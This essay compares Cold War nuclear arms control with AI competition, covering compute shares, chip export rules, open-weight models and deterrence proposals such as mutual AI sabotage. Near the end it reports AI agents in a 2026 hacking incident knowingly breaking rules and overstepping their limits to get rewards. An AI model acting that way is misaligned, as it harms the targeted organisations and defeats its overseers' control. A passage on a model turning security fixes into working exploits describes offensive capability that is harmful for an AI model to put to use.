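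The freeze left the Soviet Union with 2,358 launchers and the United States with 1,710. The United States could accept the smaller number because it had about twice as many warheads and far more long-range bombers, which the agreement left out, and it was already fitting several warheads to a single missile. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. *Parity* meant that these different advantages came close enough to cancelling out. This was a political judgement, and each government could make it because it had to compare its forces with only one other country's. Many in Congress still disliked the unequal numbers. Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to ask for equality in any later treaty, and in 1974 Brezhnev and Gerald Ford agreed on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers.

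Having only two parties does not explain why agreement took so long. It made a deal easier to draft once both sides wanted one, but it gave them no reason to want one. There had been two superpowers since 1945, yet the American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected Dwight Eisenhower's proposal for mutual aerial inspection in 1955. Circumstances had changed by the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles, both governments remembered the Cuban missile crisis, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

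### Third parties

The two superpowers often reached settlements without involving their allies. To end the Cuban crisis, Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey without telling the Turkish government, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba without consulting Fidel Castro. Waltz admired this independence from allies, but it had limits. Castro refused to let inspectors onto the island, so the Americans had to check the missiles on the decks of departing Soviet ships.

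British and French nuclear forces caused a more lasting problem. Moscow argued that their missiles were also aimed at the Soviet Union, so a fair balance had to include them. Washington replied that it could not bargain over weapons it did not control. In May 1972 Semyonov said the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines for the United States and its NATO allies combined, 41 of them American. If the allies built more than they already had in service or under construction, Moscow would claim the right to add submarines too. The United States rejected the claim, but both countries signed.

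The dispute returned in talks on medium-range missiles in Europe. In December 1982 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov offered to cut the Soviet force there to 162 missiles, the number Moscow attributed to Britain and France. Washington refused, and the talks broke down a year later. Mikhail Gorbachev eventually dropped the demand to count British and French missiles, and the 1987 treaty abolished only American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of this class. The two smaller arsenals thus complicated a deal between the superpowers but were too small to prevent one.

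China was a harder case because it belonged to neither camp for long. In July 1963, while American, British and Soviet negotiators were in Moscow to agree a partial nuclear test ban, Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's bomb programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, three weeks before China tested a bomb, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject with Dobrynin, who treated a Chinese bomb as something the world would have to accept.

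Kissinger and Allison's description of the superpowers as duopolists therefore fits only part of the record. The superpowers worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most other countries were to give up the bomb. But in 1964 they could not agree to stop China, the new nuclear power that worried them most, from getting it. Khrushchev had quarrelled with Beijing, but he would have lost his claim to lead the communist world if he had joined the Americans in attacking another communist state. His rivalry with Washington still mattered more to him than their shared interest in stopping China.

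Five years later the roles reversed. Chinese and Soviet troops fought in March 1969 over an island in the Ussuri River (Zhenbao to the Chinese, Damansky to the Russians), and again in Central Asia in August. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. Nixon had already told his advisers that a Chinese defeat would be against American interests. The Soviet and Chinese premiers, Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport in September and the crisis eased, although in October Chinese leaders still feared an attack and dispersed from the capital.

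Neither explanation of the peace fully fits the episode. Two nuclear states had fought, so nuclear weapons did not prevent every clash between their owners, though the fighting stayed limited and Waltz's claim was only about major war. Bipolarity does not easily account for the episode either, because one of the gravest nuclear crises of the period involved only one of the two superpowers. The Soviet question to Washington can support either a bipolar or a tripolar view of the system. Moscow cared most about the other superpower's reaction, as one would expect in a bipolar world, but both superpowers were now planning around China as if it were a third pole.

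China also affected the superpowers' bargain. When the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a limited missile defense in 1967, he justified it mainly as protection against a future Chinese attack, but Moscow had to consider whether it could also intercept Soviet missiles. In 1970 Semyonov suggested that the superpowers act together against any third country that planned a nuclear provocation. The Americans thought the proposal was aimed at China and declined. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, three months before he signed the SALT agreements in Moscow, and Kissinger believed that the opening to China had made the Soviet leaders more willing to deal.

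The Cold War was therefore more bipolar on some subjects than on others. Nuclear arms control had two sides, but diplomacy in Asia had three by 1969, and the third may have helped the other two reach agreement. The period gives fairly good support to the claim that two parties find it easier to write a deal. It gives much weaker support to the claim that two powers are less likely to fight, because secure nuclear retaliation also explains the peace.

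### China's build-up and the end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty in the series that began with SALT. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. It also limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to these limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.

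Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, named the Trump administration's two priorities for arms control after New START. It wanted a deal covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and an answer to the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile. China's disarmament ambassador replied that his country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage because the United States and Russia had to cut first. An earlier American attempt to bring China into talks failed in 2020.

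China's arsenal is still much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. China has about 620 warheads, while Russia and the United States together hold around 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026). Even if China had 1,000 warheads by 2030, that would be only about a quarter of either country's present stockpile. But China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

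*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, nevertheless concluded that a "more volatile tripolar" nuclear order had already replaced the bipolar one. Warhead counts alone do not support this conclusion, but American planning does. SIPRI notes that advocates of a larger US arsenal cite China's new deployments as a reason to put more warheads on existing missiles. Russia has to consider any such increase too, even if it is aimed at China. *Strategic stability in a new era* cites the strategist Andrew Krepinevich on the underlying difficulty that no country can match the combined arsenals of two others if all three are trying to do so.

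Earlier success at arms control made China's arsenal matter more, because a third country can more easily upset limits between two others when those limits are low. When the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads each, a few hundred Chinese ones hardly affected the balance. A Chinese stockpile of 620 is substantial compared with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, even though most of the stockpile remains in storage.

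New START also ended for reasons other than China. Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following year. Without inspections, the warhead limit became hard to monitor. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford University's CISAC, mentions a US assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit in 2024. Trump also said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China. SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal had risen by only about 20 warheads over the previous year, so accepting Putin's one-year offer would probably have put the United States at little disadvantage.

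The limits may have outlasted the treaty. In February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect them for as long as the United States did. If both countries prefer this to a new build-up, they could maintain an informal settlement. It would be less secure than the treaty because, as Kristensen and Korda point out, the two sides no longer officially declare how many weapons they have deployed.

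Attempts at three-way talks have produced little so far. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held the first three-way summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In a joint statement, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, notes that the statement gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations on cuts. A day later, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to *Рябков* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

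Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. He blames Trump for wasting chances to negotiate, including Putin's offer. In his view, the obstacle is a lack of political effort, which could block talks between two governments as easily as talks among three.

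In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement did not repeat the usual Chinese demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said that morning that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. A cut of that size would leave the United States with roughly 1,700 warheads against about 4,400 for Russia, so the United States would be unlikely to agree unless Russia made cuts too. Russia has long answered American demands to include China by asking for Britain and France to be included as well.

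## How many poles there are in AI

It is fairly clear which governments belong in nuclear talks, but much less clear who would have to take part in a settlement on AI. The argument's third premise is that more than two actors matter in AI. Dozens of organisations train large AI models, but far fewer are strong enough to count as poles.

### Three tests

Three questions help identify the poles. The first is whether an actor can reach the frontier alone, with chips, money and researchers under its own control. If it cannot, it has little to give up in a settlement. The second is whether it can use force against a rival or resist a rival's force. An actor that cannot resist force depends on whoever protects it. The third is whether it can sign an agreement and keep it without anyone's permission. An actor that needs permission to keep a promise is not a full party to the deal.

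The United States passes all three tests. Its one weakness is that a single company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China has nuclear weapons and can sign treaties, but it is doubtful whether it can reach the frontier or wants to. In the *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar told a congressional committee that China was developing every layer of AI, from chips to applications, but that its policymakers were not aiming for AGI. The United States still has to plan for a nuclear-armed state with its own chip industry and dozens of AI developers.

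The leading American laboratories train the best models, mostly on other companies' hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from firms such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, according to *AI Chip Owners* by the research institute Epoch AI. Google is the most self-sufficient. It holds around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself. But Google still depends on TSMC's factories and, unlike a state, has no military.

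Chinese laboratories are more exposed. Moonshot, one of the best known, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company is not a pole if a change in American rules can halve its pace of releases.

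Mistral trains its own models in France, but none ranks among the world's ten best. France could defend Mistral's data centres and has nuclear weapons, so the French government comes closer to being a pole than the company does. France might complicate a settlement on AI much as its missile submarines complicated the SALT talks.

TSMC is the oddest case because it builds no AI models but could halt almost everyone's AI progress by closing its factories. Every major actor therefore plans around it, but they treat it as governments once treated oil fields, as something to protect or to keep from an enemy. TSMC cannot defend its factories, and American export rules restrict which chips it can make for whom.

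| Candidate | Can it reach the frontier alone? | Can it use or resist force? | Can it sign and keep an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, while Taiwan supplies chips | Yes | Yes, if its companies comply |
| China | Not at present | Yes | Yes, if its companies comply |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | Only on rented chips | No | Only within US law |
| Moonshot | No | No | Only within Chinese law |
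| Mistral | No | No, though France can | Only within French and EU law |
| TSMC | No, it builds no models | No | Only within Taiwanese law and US export rules |

### Counting by compute

These answers are all yes or no, but strength is a matter of degree. The *effective number of poles* is one way to take account of that. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the actors' shares of total capability, then

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … )

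Two equal powers give N = 2. If one has a 90 per cent share and the other 10 per cent, N is only 1.2, because squaring the shares gives the larger power most of the weight.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Other countries received the remaining 18 per cent. If a single country had all of it, N would be 1 / (0.72² + 0.10² + 0.18²), or 1.78. If it were split into very small shares among many countries, N would be close to 1.89.

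Much of the figure of 1.8 or 1.9 comes from countries other than the United States and China, so it does not mean that those two are nearly equal. If we count only them, the American share is 88 per cent and N falls to 1.3. The same formula gives 1.95 for the American and Soviet missile launchers in the 1972 interim agreement. Measured by compute, AI is therefore closer to having one pole than the Cold War ever was after the Soviet Union caught up in missiles.

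Counting by company gives a very different answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
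| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% |

N is 4.5 for these shares. The estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million), and they are a year old in a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using nine months earlier.

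Adding China would raise the number slightly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. This implies a total of about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Dozens of companies and other users shared those chips, but if Beijing had put them all into one national project, N would have risen to about 5.4.

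The American companies are also less separate than they appear in the table. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. The five developers together used only a little over a third of the world's AI compute, if we take Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Much of the rest runs services such as advertising and search. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* predicts that the top laboratories will take a much larger share within a few years. A company with enough money could therefore move up the table quickly, which no country could do with nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

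### Who leads, and by how much

Compute is an input, and a developer can make up for having less by using it well. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranks the models themselves. On 8 December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of its top ten places, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47. In January the best Chinese model had trailed the leader by only 4 points.

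Part of this change comes from the test. Artificial Analysis now gives 60 per cent of the weight to unpublished questions, and models tend to do worse on questions their developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the old test probably overstated their abilities. But the latest widening of the gap, from 12 points to 18, is due to new American models. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

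China is much closer on other measures. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. A summary of Stanford's index on BestHub gives 2.7 per cent for March. A percentage gap depends heavily on how a test is scaled. On the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points is 28 per cent of the leader's score. The harder test is probably the better guide to who is at the frontier, since it gives more weight to long, complex tasks.

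The top-ranked AI model changes often, but the lead mostly passes among American companies. On the Artificial Analysis index, xAI's Grok 4 took first place in July 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to BestHub. These changes barely affect the balance between the United States and China, but they make it harder to call any one company a pole. Beijing has little reason to plan around OpenAI in particular if Google or Anthropic may be ahead by the time the plan is ready.

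China's position also depends little on any single company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American companies at the frontier with dozens of capable Chinese developers. In June 2026 Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking measures popularity rather than capability, and none of the Chinese developers leads the field. Gul argues that this breadth protects China if one or two companies fail, and makes its progress harder for foreigners to predict. If Gul is right, the United States could safely ignore almost any one Chinese developer, but has to plan around the industry as a whole.

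### How chips concentrate power

The American lead rests largely on chips. Nvidia alone supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

The 1 per cent figure combines two disadvantages for Huawei. AI processors need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028. Nvidia will also get about 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these gaps leave Huawei with roughly a hundredth of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

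Until November 2026, Chinese developers had a legal way around the shortage. American rules limited the chips companies could ship to China, but Epoch AI noted in April that Chinese customers could generally still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November, closes much of that loophole. The US export control agency, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits.

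Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale of chip performance, or only about 760 H100s, and OpenAI was using more than two thousand times as many.

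The rule counts linked sites together, so operators cannot escape the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. They also cannot buy chips for another purpose and switch to Chinese customers later. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Separately, most companies without an American parent now need a licence to receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where the US government sees a risk that buyers will pass the chips on to China.

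No nuclear power in the Cold War had this kind of leverage over its main rival. The United States could not slow the Soviet missile programme by refusing to sell it parts. The leverage is incomplete because smugglers may already have supplied a third of China's compute. It also depends on peace around Taiwan, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of chip supplies as the United States is.

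### How open weights and cheaper training spread it

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Export controls do little to stop its spread, because running a model takes few chips. The developer cannot recall it once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in capability was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October, and the British government's AI institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

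Even an open-weight model several months behind the frontier can do serious harm. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

Training has also become cheaper for developers who follow the leaders. According to Stanford HAI, careful selection of training data helped OLMo 3.1 Think 32B perform about as well as Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese developers increasingly distil American models, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that this could undercut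 the chip controls.

These methods help a developer catch up more than they help it lead. A developer can distil a rival's model only after the rival has built it. Staying in front has meanwhile become far more expensive, with OpenAI's compute growing about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Cheaper training and open weights therefore add people who can use powerful AI much faster than they add poles, so they matter more for the danger of an engineered epidemic than for the danger of war between great powers.

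### Governments above companies

The choice between N = 1.8 and N = 4.5 depends on whether companies count as actors in their own right. Waltz's theory implies that they do not. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he distinguished hierarchy inside a state, where a government makes rules and can enforce them, from anarchy among states, where nobody can.

If OpenAI thought that Anthropic had stolen its models, it could go to court, and American marshals would enforce the judgment. China and the United States have no such court. The two companies may compete as fiercely as the two countries, but neither company has to prepare for an attack by the other. Waltz accepted that states had never been the only actors in world politics, but he defined the structure of the system by its most powerful actors, much as economists describe a market by its largest firms. On this view, the United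 States is still one pole even with five AI laboratories.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer disagrees. In *The Technopolar Moment* (Foreign Affairs, 2021), he argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors with a kind of sovereignty over the digital world they had built. After a mob stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts without waiting for a court or legislature to act. In 2023 Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, extended the argument to AI and urged governments to give technology companies a place in the international bodies that govern it.

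Recent events provide some evidence for Bremmer. OpenAI and Anthropic, both private companies, chose to tighten their defences against distillation, which has helped to delay a foreign competitor's next flagship model, Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Compute is also concentrated in private hands. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

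Governments also struggle to control what is on their own territory. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament in December that his officials could not properly enforce the new American rule because they lacked adequate records of who was buying chips in the country. He asked Washington for the names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) cautions that hosting a company's headquarters or factory does not by itself give a government control. Swiss companies, for instance, hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland.

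But the strongest examples of company power come from cases where company and government wanted the same thing. Washington was also trying to slow Chinese developers, so the blocks on distillation do not show what would have happened if it had ordered OpenAI to lift them. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is more informative because the two sides disagreed. Anthropic refused to give way, which a government department could not have done, but it could not penalize the Pentagon in return for the supply chain designation. Malaysia's difficulty is likewise better evidence about Malaysia than about companies in general, because Malaysia was trying to enforce a rule that the American government wrote.

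For questions of war and coercion, then, AI has at most two poles, and the American one has much more compute. This supports Roussel and colleagues' choice to model the race with two players, and premise 3 is false if "actors that matter" means poles. Russia is a partial exception because it has no frontier developer but has the weapons to resist anyone who has one, so a settlement that ignored its interests might not last.

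The premise looks much stronger if the concern is an AI catastrophe. One careless laboratory can lose control of a system, and one open-weight release can arm many people, whether or not the developer could defend itself against a foreign army. Vaynman and Volpe, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons, such as higher prices from government customers and access to markets that would exclude non-members. Companies are not poles in this scheme, but they are participants, and governments have to win them over.

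The number of poles could still grow. In a forecast it calls speculative, the London think tank Chatham House argues that rising defence budgets and fear of dependence on foreign suppliers may make the AI industry multipolar, with the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine all building up their own AI industries. It expects smaller countries to do better at spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it than at building the most advanced systems. That might make them less dependent on American or Chinese suppliers, but neither Washington nor Beijing would have to treat them as rivals at the frontier.

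## Deterrence among three or more AI rivals

If the number of AI powers grows, they will find it harder to base a settlement on equal strength, as the superpowers did in the 1970s. Suppose each of N powers wants forces at least *a* times as large as those of all its rivals combined. If the total is F, a power with forces f needs

f ≥ *a*(F − f)

Adding up this condition for all N powers gives F ≥ *a*(N − 1)F, so *a* cannot be more than 1/(N − 1). Two powers can match each other exactly (*a* = 1). Three powers cannot all have more than half of what their two rivals have together, and for five powers the limit is a quarter. Building more weapons does not raise this limit. If three powers have 1,000 missiles each, each faces 2,000, and if they all double their forces, each has 2,000 and faces 4,000.

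### Surviving forces

Deterrence can work without parity if enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea. It has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and thousands fewer warheads, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its nuclear programme. Before nuclear weapons, a country that size would have needed a powerful ally.

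Several enemies could still wear down a small force. Suppose a country has 400 warheads and an attacker destroys 70 per cent of them, which leaves 120. If a second attacker destroys 70 per cent of those, only 36 are left. Thirty-six warheads could kill millions of people, but the country might have to divide them between two enemies.

This is close to the worst case, because it assumes the second attack works as well as the first. If most of the 120 survivors are on submarines that the first attacker could not find, the second may not find them either. The attackers would also have to trust each other, since each would want the victim to retaliate against the other.

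The victim can also prepare. To keep 120 warheads after both attacks, it could more than triple its arsenal, to 1,333, or hide its weapons well enough that each attack destroys 45 per cent of them instead of 70. Hiding them better would alarm other countries less.

Nuclear deterrence can therefore work among several powers, at least if they can afford forces that would survive a first strike, such as missile submarines. AI developers have no equivalent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a state that loses the race to AGI as having nothing left to retaliate with, so in that model any deterrence has to work before the race ends.

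### Sabotage as a deterrent

The best-known proposal for deterrence among AI rivals is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put forward in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others, while a state that lost control of one might destroy everyone. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so rivals would sabotage the project before it was complete, starting covertly and escalating to physical attack if necessary. If every state expects this, none will try to get superintelligence alone.

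In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a rough probability. In this version, the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
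3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI in the way the theory predicts.

The main reason to believe the first claim is that AI could automate AI research, so a small lead would grow quickly. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and they might not see the danger in time. A reason to believe the second claim is that Washington could hardly make a binding promise to spare China once nobody had the power to enforce it. However, China might fear escalation, or hope to copy American advances soon enough to avoid domination. The third claim rests largely on the American public, which cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. The United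 States might still think China was bluffing, or move its AI projects to better protected sites.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in a commentary for RAND, pointed out a flaw in the threat to sabotage a rival's AI programme. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work or a rival destroys it. If the loss is the same either way, the state may as well resist and hope that the sabotage fails. According to MIRI's analysis, sabotage would probably only delay a determined state. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. To deter a state that expects to rule the world, rivals would have to threaten damage well beyond its AI projects, which would be much more likely to start a war.

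Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not stop the programme. Rivals could aim it at especially dangerous methods, above all fully automated AI research. A state could then keep its programme by choosing a safer method, so it would lose less by giving in than by being attacked. This answers the RAND objection only if rivals can tell from outside which method a laboratory is using.

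Mazarr also objects that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that because nobody would know when a rival had reached the critical point, each side would grow more paranoid about the other and might attack on weak evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such fears could cause a war, but they blame the fears on the race to superintelligence and think that agreed warnings and inspections would make the race less volatile. They may be right about the cause, but a government that announced in advance that it would attack foreign data centres would give its rivals a new reason to strike first.

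Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can usually see who launched it, and the victim's surviving missiles will almost certainly get through. AI progress has no moment as obvious as a nuclear attack, attackers can hide their identity, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work. The target can also deter the saboteur by threatening to retaliate. In 2018, for example, the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

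Hendrycks and Khoja reject this comparison because they see MAIM as a form of preemption, closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme than to retaliation. They therefore argue that it does not require the victim to identify the attacker. But the states with the leading AI developers have nuclear weapons, which Iran did not.

### When the developer is a company

A deterrent threat has to influence whoever makes the decision. China would threaten the US government, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI decide what to train. Delaney treats the United States as one actor, reasoning that Washington would probably take more control once China began sabotage. That is plausible, but deterrence would already have failed by then. MIRI's analysis suggests that the threat could even have the opposite effect before any sabotage, because a government that fears losing the race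 may not dare to slow down the firms that might win it.

Having several companies also makes the United States harder to sabotage. If an attack disables the leading laboratory, the next one takes the lead, and the country is set back only by the gap between the two. American developers are often close in capability, so that gap could be a matter of weeks. To cause a longer delay, China would have to attack several developers at once, along with cloud companies whose data centres also serve banks and hospitals. Such an attack would look much more like the start of a war, which makes China's threat to launch it less believable.

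For the same reason, a country with several developers cannot easily reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might avert a preventive war by making its adversaries more confident that it would not use an AI lead to crush them. But a president's promise would do little to reassure them about a company that might resist government control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller mentions that private development could also calm Beijing, because its leaders may doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory. They would then have less reason to fear American domination, though more reason to fear an accident.

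### Unknown attackers

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the damage from sabotage does not depend on knowing who did it. But they also want states to use mild attacks as warnings, so that a rival learns which activities others will not accept. Anonymous attacks are poor warnings, especially among many rivals. If there are only two powers, the victim can guess whom it has alarmed, but if there are five, it may not know who wants it to stop, what exactly it should stop doing or whom it should negotiate with.

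More suspects also make retaliation against the wrong country more likely. Suppose all the suspects seemed equally likely to attack beforehand, and the evidence found afterwards is ten times as likely if one particular suspect is guilty as if any one of the others is. With two suspects, the victim can be 91 per cent sure (10/11) that this suspect is guilty. With five, it can be only 71 per cent sure (10/14), so retaliating would carry a 29 per cent chance of attacking an innocent country.

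The calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the evidence. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, which could let a third party provoke two others into fighting. Cold War strategists called this a *catalytic war*, and Semyonov's 1970 proposal for joint action against nuclear provocation by a third country shows that Moscow took the risk seriously. A race with only two powers doesn't carry this risk, because neither has another rival to frame.

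Russia is the state with the most obvious motive for sabotage. It cannot compete at the frontier of AI, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage those who can. If Russia damaged an American laboratory and the United States blamed China, both of Russia's stronger rivals would suffer. A company might have a similar motive on a smaller scale, and Mueller notes that much of his advice on deterring attacks would also apply to AI companies that attack competitors.

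An AI system might also cause an incident that no government ordered. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, but if an American agent broke into a Chinese laboratory during a crisis, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government.

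The most likely provocations are probably too small to start a war on their own. Mueller points out that no country could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and that an attack small enough to conceal may do only limited damage. He also thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. A forged cyberattack would be more dangerous if two countries were already close to war, for example over Taiwan. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that automated weapons and defences might then escalate a "flash war" before leaders understood what was happening. Even a hot line might be too slow to stop it.

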